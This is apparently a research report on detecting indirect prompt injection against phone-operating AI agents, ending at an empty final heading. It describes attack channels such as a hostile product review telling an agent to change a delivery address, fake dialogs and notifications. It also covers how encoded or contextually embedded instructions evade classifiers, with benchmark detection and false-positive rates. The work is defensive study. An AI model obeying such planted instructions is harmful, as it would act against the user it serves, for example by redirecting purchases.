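# The limits of detecting prompt injection on mobile AI agents

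## What is prompt injection on a phone agent, and where do detectors sit?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model. The model receives its instructions and the content it reads through the same channel, as text or images, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker exploits this by writing instructions into the content. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in an email, web page or comment that someone else's model will read.

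Mobile agents are AI systems that read a phone's screen and tap, type and swipe to carry out a user's task. Indirect prompt injection ("injection" from here on) is the kind that threatens them, because strangers write much of what any phone displays. A detector is a separate component that decides whether a piece of content, or the agent's own behaviour, shows an injection. It can miss a real injection or flag something harmless, and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

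Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a well-reviewed phone charger and have it sent home. The agent opens a shopping app, searches, picks a product and scrolls through the reviews. One reviewer begins with ordinary remarks about charging speed and then, in the same tone, tells any AI assistant handling the purchase to change the delivery address first. To plant this instruction, the reviewer needs only an account with the shop, not access to the user's phone.

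### Phone agents in public use

Such agents are now consumer products. The most widely available is the task automation in Google's Gemini assistant, which opens an app on a virtual screen, taps through it and stops just before checkout so that the user can confirm. In March 2026 it worked with six ride and food apps, first on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and then on Google's Pixel 10. By 12 November the list of permitted apps had grown to 114 (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*). That week Google announced it was extending the feature to the UK, India and Japan. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, used it for groceries, food orders and rides and found the experience imperfect but futuristic.

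ByteDance released a consumer version of its Doubao Phone Assistant in China on 14 September, with the "operate phone" feature in beta and Nubia's NaviX Ultra as the first handset, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) describes the feature as working across apps through simulated taps and supported tools. By mid-October, the makers of 151 apps, including WeChat, Taobao and Alipay, had refused automation, and ByteDance's team had promised not to operate those apps, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*.

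Several other products are called phone agents but don't operate the phone's screen. Anthropic's Claude Duet and Meta's Muse each run on their own virtual machine (Grush, 2026, *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026*). Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27 in September (Apple, 2026). Siri AI reaches other companies' apps through functions that the apps declare in advance. EconoTimes' *Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems* (2026) dates the developer preview of this feature to 3 November and reports that customer integrations are still to come. Android offers both declared functions and screen operation. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes the functions alongside Computer Control, the framework through which a preinstalled assistant operates an app's ordinary interface. Injections can reach either kind of assistant,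 since either may read a stranger's message, but an agent that works from the screen takes in whatever the app is showing.

### The agent loop

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered nine mobile agents in *From Assistants to Adversaries*. Some were preinstalled by phone makers, some were ordinary apps, and some were research frameworks that control the phone from a computer. They found that all nine follow the same basic workflow. The agent interprets the user's request and splits it into smaller tasks. It then reads the screen, chooses an action, carries it out, and checks the new screen to judge whether the action had the intended effect. It repeats these steps until the user's request is complete.

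Google's *Android Computer Control* describes how an assistant operates apps on Android. The assistant requests a session covering up to six apps, and the system asks the user's permission. The apps then run on a background display, where the assistant captures the screen and simulates taps, swipes and typing. It can hand control back to the user, for instance to confirm a transaction.

An agent can read a screen in two forms. One is a screenshot, from which a model picks out words, icons and their positions. The other is the accessibility tree, a structured description of the interface that Android provides to assistive software. It lists each button or text field with its text, its position and whether it responds to a tap. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) examined two research frameworks that rely mainly on the tree, because it uses fewer resources and is more reliable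 than screenshots alone. Computer Control works from screenshots. The two forms can differ in what they show, which gives attackers another way to target the agent.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile Probe*, put the loop in symbols. Let *g* be the user's goal, *s*ₜ the screen at step *t*, and π the agent's policy, meaning whatever rule turns a screen into an action. With the goal held fixed, the agent's action is

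*a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ),

and a whole run, or trajectory, is the sequence *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, … , *s*_T. Now suppose that at step *k* the agent arrives at a screen containing planted content δ. Instead of *s*ₖ it sees *s*ₖ ⊕ δ, the same screen with the addition rendered into it, and its action becomes π(*s*ₖ ⊕ δ). The attacker does nothing further. If that one action is opening the address form rather than the basket, the next screen is the address form, and the rest of the run follows from there.

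The agent may also ignore the planted text. Deivasigamani and colleagues sorted their trials by how far the injection got: the agent rejected it outright, took it into its plan, performed at least one unauthorised step, or completed what the attacker wanted. Most of their injections told the agent to look up the phone's build number and report it. On the framework MobileRun, the attack succeeded in 82% of trials with one open-weight model (Gemma4:31B) and 54% with another (Qwen3.6:35B). On Mobile-Use, which divides the work among specialised components, the figures were 75% and 15%. Because a build number is fairly innocuous and each combination of attack and set-up had only five trials, these percentages are weak evidence of how often Gemini or Doubao would hand over an address. They show that the model and the framework make a large difference even before a detector is added.

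### What a stranger can put on the screen

An attacker can inject prompts into a web page through invisible elements and altered code. Attackers have fewer options on a phone because Android isolates apps. Jin and colleagues compared five injection channels by the privilege each requires, whether its content stays up long enough for the agent to capture it, and how much text the channel can hold.

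Ordinary text is the easiest channel for an attacker to use. Messages, emails, reviews and social posts need no permission and no malicious app, they stay on the screen, and they have room for detailed instructions. The charger review is an example, since its author looks like a customer to the shop.

A second channel is a fake dialog inside a repackaged app, a copy of a legitimate app that somebody has altered and redistributed. Any Android app can draw what it likes in its own window, so the altered copy can show a convincing system prompt without asking for extra permissions. But the user has to install the copy, and the agent has to open it. Siddiqui found that Gemini's list of permitted apps pairs each app's name with its signing certificate, so only the official Play Store version qualifies, which narrows this route considerably. This check doesn't stop a hostile review inside the genuine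 app. Jin and colleagues based their tests on these two channels, text and fake dialogs, and their automated attacks succeeded more often than hand-written ones.

They left notifications out because banners vanish quickly and show only a few words. That reasoning holds for an agent that works from screenshots, but not for an assistant that reads notifications as text. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) demonstrated this: the security firm's researchers got past Google's existing defences and manipulated Gemini on Android through notifications from WhatsApp, Slack and SMS. Google responded by improving a content classifier on its servers, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the wild, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*. The firm's earlier work used calendar invitations. Deivasigamani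 and colleagues also tested calendar entries, notes and the notes field of a contact, though a stranger could seldom write in the last two.

An overlay is a window that one app draws on top of another. Android withholds the permission for it (SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW) by default, so Jin and colleagues excluded overlays from the unprivileged attacks. Wu and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, who has a harmless-looking app on the phone and has persuaded the user to grant it sensitive permissions. None of the nine agents withstood this attacker's transparent overlays and pop-ups. An overlay attack needs an installed app and the user's consent, while the review needs neither, so text is the first channel to worry about for an agent that shops, reads messages and browses posts.

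### Where detectors sit

A detector can act before content reaches the agent, before an action takes effect, or across the whole run.

A content classifier sits at the first point and judges text or a screenshot before the agent uses it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes such classifiers for Gemini's handling of emails and files. If every item contains malicious instructions, the system blocks the response. If only some do, it filters those out and answers from the rest. The user is notified when a defence is triggered. Emails and files are easy to filter because they arrive as separate items. But the hostile review is on the same screen as the price, the other reviews and the button that adds the charger to the basket, so a phone agent has to cut out part of the screen or do without all of it.

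At the second point, the agent has chosen an action but not yet performed it. A detector here can compare the action with the user's request. If the user asked for a charger to be sent home, for example, changing the delivery address does not match the request. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes the safeguards that the company's consumer product has at this point. Gemini aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or changes details such as a delivery address, and it may hand over to the user for passwords, payment details and final transactions. These safeguards are not strictly detectors, because they depend on the type of action. Gemini would ask about a new address whether a hostile review or the user's own house move prompted the change, while a detector would have to tell those two cases apart.

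At the third point, a behaviour monitor judges the agent's actions across the whole run, often by how far they depart from normal ones (anomaly detection). It might flag a shopping task that moves into the contacts app and then into a chat, even if each tap looked unremarkable. For Gemini, Google leaves much of this monitoring to the user, who can watch the task live and stop it. The same help page calls such monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and warns that the built-in safeguards cannot guarantee protection. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* promises further safeguards against prompt injection for Gemini's actions on Android but doesn't describe how they work.

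How the system responds to a flag depends on where the flag is raised. It can drop the content, stop the task or ask the user. Dropping one review does little harm, even if the review was innocent. Stopping the task leaves the user to buy the charger by hand. Asking lets the task continue, but the user has to make the decision and may see only a question about an address, with no sign of the review that led to it. A monitor that needs several actions to recognise a pattern may not flag it until after the address has changed.

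### How to count a detector's errors

Most detectors score each item and flag those that score above a threshold. In an invented example, a tester runs a content classifier on 1,200 product reviews, 200 of which contain injections.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with an injection | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Harmless reviews | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of real injections that the detector flags, here 170 of 200, or 85%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the remaining 15%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The first two rates are calculated over injections only and the third over harmless items only, but accuracy combines both groups. A classifier that flagged nothing would therefore be right about 1,000 of the 1,200 reviews, an accuracy of 83%, while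 missing every attack.

Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more inputs, but doesn't make it better at telling injections from harmless reviews. It might now flag 190 of the injections and 80 of the harmless reviews, which lowers the miss rate from 15% to 5% but raises the false-positive rate from 2% to 8%.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen injection above a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means that every injection scores above every harmless item. The 200 injections and 1,000 harmless reviews form 200,000 pairs, and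 an AUROC of 0.97 would mean that the injection has the higher score in about 194,000 of them. Both of the thresholds just described are compatible with that figure, so an operator cannot use it to determine how many attacks will get through at a given threshold.

Nor is a miss the same as a successful attack, since the agent may read the injection and carry on shopping. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. With a content classifier in front of the agent,

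attack success rate = miss rate × share of missed injections that the agent obeys.

If the classifier misses 15% of injections and the agent obeys 54% of those that reach it, about 8% of attacks succeed. This estimate assumes that the injections the classifier misses are no more persuasive than the ones it catches, and that future attacks will resemble those in the test.

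## Why do classifiers miss attacks unlike those they were trained on?

The estimate that about 8% of attacks succeed is based on the assumption that future injections will resemble the tested ones. When they don't, a content classifier can do far worse than its test score suggests because of how developers train it.

### How developers train a classifier

Most content classifiers begin as a small, general-purpose language model. Developers collect a pile of harmless texts and a pile of injections, label them, and fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its weights until its output matches the labels. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, follows this procedure with a Microsoft model that also underlies several public detectors. The model turns a text into a list of numbers, *h*. A final layer computes two scores from *h*, *z*₀ for "harmless" and *z*₁ for "injection",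 and these give the probability of an injection:

*p* = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₀) + exp(*z*₁)).

Each training example then incurs a penalty, the cross-entropy loss. It equals −log *p* if the label is "injection" and −log(1 − *p*) if the label is "harmless", so a confident wrong answer gets the largest penalty. The training program shifts the weights a little to reduce the penalty and moves on to the next batch. Akhi used 4,212 prompts in batches of 16 and went through them twice. The finished classifier flags a text when *p* is above 0.5.

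An injection is an instruction that the user did not give, but most classifiers never receive the user's request. Training penalizes them only for disagreeing with the labels, so it rewards any feature that separates text labeled as an injection from other text, whether or not that feature has anything to do with who gave the instruction.

A classifier's performance depends heavily on the examples used to train it. Prismor trained *prompt-guard-1.5b* on only about 10,000 labelled examples, in 25 minutes and for $1.50 of computing. For *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) assembled 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. Some formats attackers use, such as CSV files, were rare in that data, so they generated 435 more samples to fill the gaps.

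Developers also have to decide what the "injection" label means. In Meta's first Prompt Guard, it covered "out of place" commands and instructions directed at a language model, according to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes the next version, from which Meta dropped the label as "too broad to be useful". This version targets explicit, known attack patterns, in which a text openly tries to override earlier instructions. The hostile charger review doesn't do this openly, so it may fall outside what Meta built the detector to catch.

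### What separates the two piles

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the problem in terms of information. Let *y* be the label and φ(*x*) a surface feature of the text *x*, such as its position in the prompt. Suppose that

I(φ(*x*); *y*) ≫ I(intent(*x*); *y*),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Training can then reach a low penalty by using φ alone. They tested this on language models that developers had fine-tuned to resist injections. One such model, given two harmless exam questions in a row, refused 6% of the questions in first place and 90% of those in second place. Injections in training data tend to come late in a prompt, and the model had picked up the position. These were agents' own models rather than separate detectors, but the developers had fine-tuned them on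 the same kind of labelled piles.

Akhi tried to remove such shortcuts. Both malicious and harmless instructions appeared inside and after a quoted document, and some of each contained words such as "ignore". The classifier scored 100% when training and test prompts came from a random split of the same pool. Akhi then withheld three types of attack from training: encoded instructions, instructions cut into pieces for the model to reassemble, and a few instructions in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for flagging every prompt. The classifier caught 88.1% of the instructions in pieces but only 18.2% of the encoded ones. Training on a quarter of the data made no clear difference, so more prompts of the familiar types would probably not have helped.

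In a further test with unfamiliar encodings, adding 24 examples of the withheld attacks to the training data raised the classifier's detection of malicious encoded prompts from 23.3% to 96.0%. But the share of harmless encoded prompts it classified correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. It had seen encoded attacks but no harmless encoded text, and it now flagged almost anything encoded. Each group had only 50 synthetic prompts, but the changes are far too large to be explained by the small sample size.

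Classifiers can also use the source of a text as a shortcut. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of the text, on material from 18 datasets. Several datasets held only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe could label their items correctly just by recognising the dataset. A second classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. A probe on one model reached an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test items came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin withheld each dataset from training and tested on it. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Between 28% and 44% of the most heavily weighted features lost at least half their weight when Fomin removed one dataset or another from training. However, disabling 14 of these features barely changed the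 result, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the drop.

A detector that recognised indirect injections as such should score an instruction differently when it appears inside someone else's document. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) gave three public detectors the same mildly worded instructions alone and inside a document. ProtectAI v2, a widely compared detector, gave them an average score of 0.523 alone and 0.070 in the document. To test whether length caused the drop, Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of either coherent text or neutral padding. The score was 0.007 in the coherent text and 0.600 in the padding. The ordinary remarks in the charger review are the same kind of coherent text. The other two detectors, both versions of Prompt Guard 2, scored the instructions below 0.05 with or without a document.

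### Fifteen detectors on an agent's tool outputs

An agent's detector often has to judge text unlike anything in its training set. Many agents call tools, such as functions that search a mailbox or look up a product, which return a record, a list or a one-line confirmation. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) asked whether scores on public benchmarks predict how detectors behave on these outputs. Liu tested fifteen downloadable detectors and two general-purpose language models acting as judges. The judges received the user's request and the tool output, and had to determine whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for.

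To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu used two agent benchmarks. AgentDojo has tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and with no attack in the data, so every output was harmless. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

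To collect injected outputs, Liu planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and counted any output that differed from its clean version as injected. Liu had first tried searching for the attack text, but AgentDojo breaks long text across lines when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output carrying one common attack as harmless.

AgentDojo has its own attacks and places to put them, such as the description of a calendar event. τ-bench has neither, so Liu added instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names in the shop's catalogue. A marketplace seller could write those names. The study also used BIPIA, an older benchmark that puts injections in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

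To compare detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless items in a given benchmark, then measured its detection rate at that threshold. The first three columns below give those rates for seven of the detectors and both judges. The last two show the detectors' results on harmless AgentDojo outputs at their default thresholds. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of the task's outputs.

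| | BIPIA injections caught | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 17.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
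| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% | – | – |
| Llama judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% | – | – |

PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Prismor scores 72.2% on one of the two agent benchmarks and 15.2% on the other, while Sheltron scores higher on the benchmark where Prismor scores lower. Sheltron's makers report an F1 score of 0.99 on their own test set (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct), but Sheltron scores only 20.1% on one of these benchmarks.

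Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. None of these differs significantly from zero. With only fifteen detectors, the test could miss a moderate relationship, so the rankings in the last two pairs may still be related. But the correlations are too low to justify choosing a detector by its rank on a single benchmark.

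PIGuard's 2.1% is low because many of AgentDojo's harmless outputs scored as high as the injections. At its default threshold, the detector caught 73.1% of the injections but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same test. Raising the threshold enough to avoid flagging them also let nearly all the injections through.

In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short message confirming the update, and PIGuard scores it 1.00, the highest possible score. If the system drops flagged outputs or stops the task, the user's request fails even though there was no attack. Because AgentDojo's tasks average three or four outputs each, a detector that flags 29.5% of outputs blocks 59.8% of tasks. ProtectAI v2 did worse on τ-bench, flagging 66.9% of the harmless outputs and blocking 80.3% of the tasks. It flagged only 0.5%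 of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so testing it only on prose would not have revealed the problem.

Detectors' false-positive rates were correlated between the agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Testing a detector on one set of tool outputs can therefore give a developer some idea of how often it will raise false alarms on another, even though its detection rate on the first set may be a poor guide to its detection rate on the second.

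Unlike the classifiers, the judges saw the user's request, so its absence cannot explain the attacks they missed. They caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks, which is respectable but below the best detectors. Memorization cannot explain the Llama judge's results on AgentDojo, because the judge's training data ends six months before that benchmark came out.

### Checking what the detectors had already seen

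Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough about their training data for an audit. Liu searched PIGuard's training set and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. None of the attacks in the test half appeared, and Liu used only that half for the main results. PIGuard's developers did nothing improper, but the two halves came from the same generator and went into the same kinds of documents, so PIGuard scored 95.1% on material similar to its training data.

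PIGuard's training set also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. Liu planted all 62 in product names on τ-bench. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an instruction from its training set and 55.8% of those carrying one of the nine it had not seen. Having trained on an instruction gave PIGuard no advantage when that instruction appeared in a tool output. Nine unseen instructions are too few for the small difference to mean anything, but a large benefit from training on the others should have been visible.

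The best evidence that detectors can handle agents' data comes from Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on inputs that include injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the five relevant datasets and found no attack text from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent, though the search could find only word-for-word copies and may have missed paraphrases. The detector still caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's injections and all 584 of τ-bench's, with almost no false alarms. Wolf Defender did nearly as well on both, but its training data is not public, and its makers report testing it on material derived from AgentDojo.

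Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. The results fit that explanation but don't quite establish it. Horizon-Labs is larger than PIGuard and accepts four times as much text at once, so the two differ in more than their training data. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent-style inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2 did reasonably well on both agent benchmarks, although Meta reports no training on agents' data. Liu's explanation for Prismor's uneven results is plausible but after the fact: AgentDojo's attacks openly address the model, so they resemble the direct injections Prismor's developers used. Akhi's experiment is better evidence that coverage matters because it changed the training examples and kept the model fixed, though its prompts were synthetic.

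### New wording, new formats and new goals

An attack can differ from a detector's training data in its wording, its format or the attacker's goal. The evidence is uneven across the three.

New wording alone lowers detection rates only slightly. PIGuard's detection rate on the BIPIA test fell only from 97.9% to 95.1% when the test was restricted to attacks it had not seen. Akhi's classifier caught all 323 test attacks of two familiar types, although none of the exact attack lines had been in its training set. Encoding changes an attack more, since none of the original words remain, and the same classifier caught fewer than one in five encoded attacks.

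A new format can undo the benefit of familiar wording, as PIGuard's results on InjecAgent's instructions show. Format here means more than punctuation. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, but its detection rate at 1% false positives rose only from 2.1% to 3.0%. Biswas's experiment suggests that format also affects ProtectAI v2, whose scores for one fixed set of instructions depended on the text around them. The sharp contrast between BIPIA and AgentDojo is weaker evidence that format matters, because the two benchmarks also differ in wording and goals.

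For new goals, Biswas again comes closest to a controlled comparison, having put different injections into the same pool of documents. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 22% of the injections that inserted scams or misinformation and 69% of those that told the model to change its output, for instance by translating it. ProtectAI v2 missed 65% and 69%, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 90% and 97%. For the output-changing injections, the AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.63, so no threshold would have separated them well from harmless documents. The AUROC is more informative than the scores of the missed attacks, which Biswas stresses were very close to zero. Those scores were low largely because the thresholds were 0.028 or lower, and any missed attack had to score below them.

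Liu found similar gaps when breaking BIPIA down by goal. Attacks in the hardest group asked the model to do a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these, while the next best detector caught 39% and no other caught more than 20%. The Qwen judge caught 61% of one group of attacks involving code but only 1% of those that altered the answer to the user's own question. Liu had instructed it to check for unrequested actions and tasks, and didn't try other instructions. These results don't fully isolate the effect of a new goal, because a different goal needs different words and most developers don't publish which goals their training data covers. No study here trained a detector on some goals and tested it on others while keeping everything else the same.

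### From tool outputs to phone screens

None of these experiments used a phone. Liu tested text in two structured formats, so any claim about screens is an inference from how classifiers learn. The inference is most direct for agents that read the accessibility tree, which also consists of short labelled fields. That format would be new to a detector trained on emails and chat messages, which could flag a brief notice that an address has been saved, just as it could flag the password confirmation. For a screenshot, the system must either extract the text first or use a classifier that works on images, and an error rate for either cannot be estimated from Liu's figures.

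The charger attack resembles several of these tests. Like all of AgentDojo's attacks, it tries to make the agent take an action, and its text, like the product names in τ-bench, is something a stranger can put in a shop. It also sits inside an ordinary review. Prismor lists injections in reviews and emails among its detector's known weaknesses. The detector's accuracy was 80% on embedded attacks and 100% on open commands to ignore earlier instructions, though the test set had only 50 handwritten injections. A shopping agent's developer has reason to test reviews separately instead of relying on an overall score.

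Horizon-Labs' results suggest training a detector on the kind of input it will screen. Meta also recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on data from the application it will protect. For phones, that would mean training on screens from many apps, with harmless examples of each format alongside the attacks. Without the harmless examples, the developer risks repeating what happened with Akhi's encoded prompts. Each app on Gemini's permitted list has its own layout and ways of confirming an action, and it is unknown whether training on some of these apps would carry over to the rest. Moving between AgentDojo and τ-bench changed Sheltron's detection rate by 75 percentage points.

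Liu's detection rates are also likely to be higher than someone defending a phone would see. The attacks came from static sets, and an attacker who wrote injections with a particular detector in mind would get more of them through. Liu also chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs on which the study then measured the detector, whereas a phone maker has to choose before seeing its users' screens. False positives don't depend on the attacker, so a phone maker could check for them by replaying ordinary tasks on clean screens and counting how many the detector would stop.

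## Why do detectors flag legitimate content?

Harmless text can look like an attack because it contains words that are common in injections, such as "ignore", or because it tells the reader to do something, as buttons, help text and security notices do. A detector that relies on either feature will raise false alarms.

### Trigger words

Li and Liu gave the name over-defence to the flagging of harmless sentences that contain words typical of injections. To measure it, they built a test set called NotInject. They started by ranking the words in a collection of injections and in a collection of ordinary requests, with rank 1 for the most frequent. For each word *w* they calculated

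Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*_b(*w*) − *R*_m(*w*),

where *R*_b is its rank among the ordinary requests and *R*_m its rank among the injections. A large value marks a word that is far more typical of injections. A language model and three human reviewers then removed irrelevant words, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences around them, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand.

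In one example, a user asks whether to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAI v2 gave the word "ignore" far more weight than the rest of the sentence and classified the question as an injection. It flagged 43% of the harmless prompts in the NotInject dataset, and Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99%.

NotInject contains no attacks, so false-positive rates on it don't show how many attacks a detector catches. In the same study, Prompt Guard caught 97% of the attacks but flagged 73% of ordinary harmless text. Llama Guard 3, another Meta model, flagged just 0.3% of NotInject but caught only 28% of the attacks.

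Li and Liu tried to reduce over-defence in their own detector by first feeding it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word cannot be an injection, so any word the detector flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from random combinations of the flagged words, added them to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The result was InjecGuard, which a later version of the paper calls PIGuard. The false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and the detection rate rose from 76% to 77%.

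The 36% false-positive rate was partly a side effect of trying to catch more attacks. Adding injections in rare formats raised the detection rate from 70% to 76%, but also raised the false-positive rate on NotInject from 25% to 36%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a smaller trade-off in a detector built from hand-written rules, where a new detection technique improved the F1 score by 0.2 percentage points but increased false positives on NotInject from 3 to 13.

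### Trigger words in context

NotInject tests trigger words in standalone sentences. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) places the same words in harmless requests to six kinds of assistant, covering shopping, travel, films, shares, Covid and Python programming. One request asks for flights from New York to Los Angeles without layovers. ProtectAI v2 flagged 27% of the harmless Python requests, 61% of the shopping requests and 82% of the travel requests. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a detector, flagged between 3% and 13%, although it had also generated the test prompts.

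InjecGuard's results are harder to interpret. In five of the six areas, it flagged at least 98% of the harmless requests and missed at least 98% of the attacks. Over-sensitivity would explain the false alarms but not the missed attacks, although Kholkar and Ahuja describe the detector as over-sensitive. They reworded the attacks to avoid common trigger words and put such words into the harmless requests, so a detector that looked only for those words would get nearly everything wrong. Misreading the detector's output labels could produce the same pattern. Another detector, Fmops, flagged 94% of NotInject in Li and Liu's test but nothing in Kholkar and Ahuja's, which gives some reason to suspect a labelling problem.

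Kholkar and Ahuja also trained a detector for each of three areas on requests of the same kind. These detectors flagged at most 2.1% of the harmless requests and missed at most 0.15% of the attacks. But on the original NotInject, their approach had a false-positive rate of 21%. Much of the improvement therefore depended on testing with text similar to the training text.

### Newer guards

Several newer models make few errors on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models. The researchers' own LLaDA-Guard and Google's ShieldGemma flagged no sentences, and five others flagged at most 3.5%, even when a sentence had three trigger words. But IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

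But developers train these models to find harmful requests, such as those involving violence or hate speech, and an instruction to change a delivery address is not harmful in that sense. Llama Guard 3, one of the models with few errors, missed most of Li and Liu's attacks. The new scores therefore don't show that a detector can avoid over-defence while catching injections.

Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that over-defence persists in detectors trained specifically on injections. They fine-tuned the same Microsoft model that Akhi used. On test data resembling its training data, the fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of another 872 harmless prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim had selected these prompts because they discussed security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models, so the 31% is a stress-test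 result and doesn't estimate the rate for ordinary traffic.

The vocabulary of these topics is enough to cause many of the errors. A simple set of keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the injections in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of a set of 1,472 harmless prompts that included the 872. The fine-tuned model also made its mistakes with high confidence. In one training run, it scored 32% of the harmless prompts at 0.9 or above and 63% at 0.1 or below, so changing the threshold moderately would have made little difference.

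Shire and Kim then tried a remedy similar to Li and Liu's, expanding the training data with harmless prompts that resembled attacks. This nearly eliminated false positives on prompts written to the same guidelines, but most false positives on the prompts from public collections remained. A developer who writes both the training examples and the test could easily conclude, wrongly, that the problem was solved.

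### Screens full of instructions

Interface text often contains instructions. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a catalogue of harmless interface text for testing agents that operate computers. Its entries include a "Skip to main content" link, a cookie notice, a maintenance announcement and a tip about dragging a column header. Even text without a command can cause a false alarm, as the password confirmation did in Liu's test.

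The following phone cases are illustrations, not test results:

- **A bank's one-time code.** The message tells the recipient never to share the code and to call the bank if they didn't request it. It combines a credential, a warning and an urgent instruction, all of which also occur in attacks. If a content classifier removes the message, the agent cannot finish a login that the user asked for.
- **A friend's message.** A friend asks for a reply with the address for Saturday's dinner. The message comes from someone other than the user and requests personal information, but answering it may be exactly what the user wants the agent to do.
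- **A checkout notice.** A shopping app asks the customer to update an incomplete delivery address before continuing. The hostile charger review asks for almost the same action.

Attackers can make injected content resemble legitimate content. *WARD* (2026) describes an attack on an agent searching the classifieds site Kleinanzeigen for used bikes in Berlin. The attacker added a "Smart Search" recommendation box that matched the site's design and the user's task, and the detector did not flag it. A stricter detector would probably catch more boxes like this one, but it would also flag more genuine recommendations.

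### Comparing the same page with and without an injection

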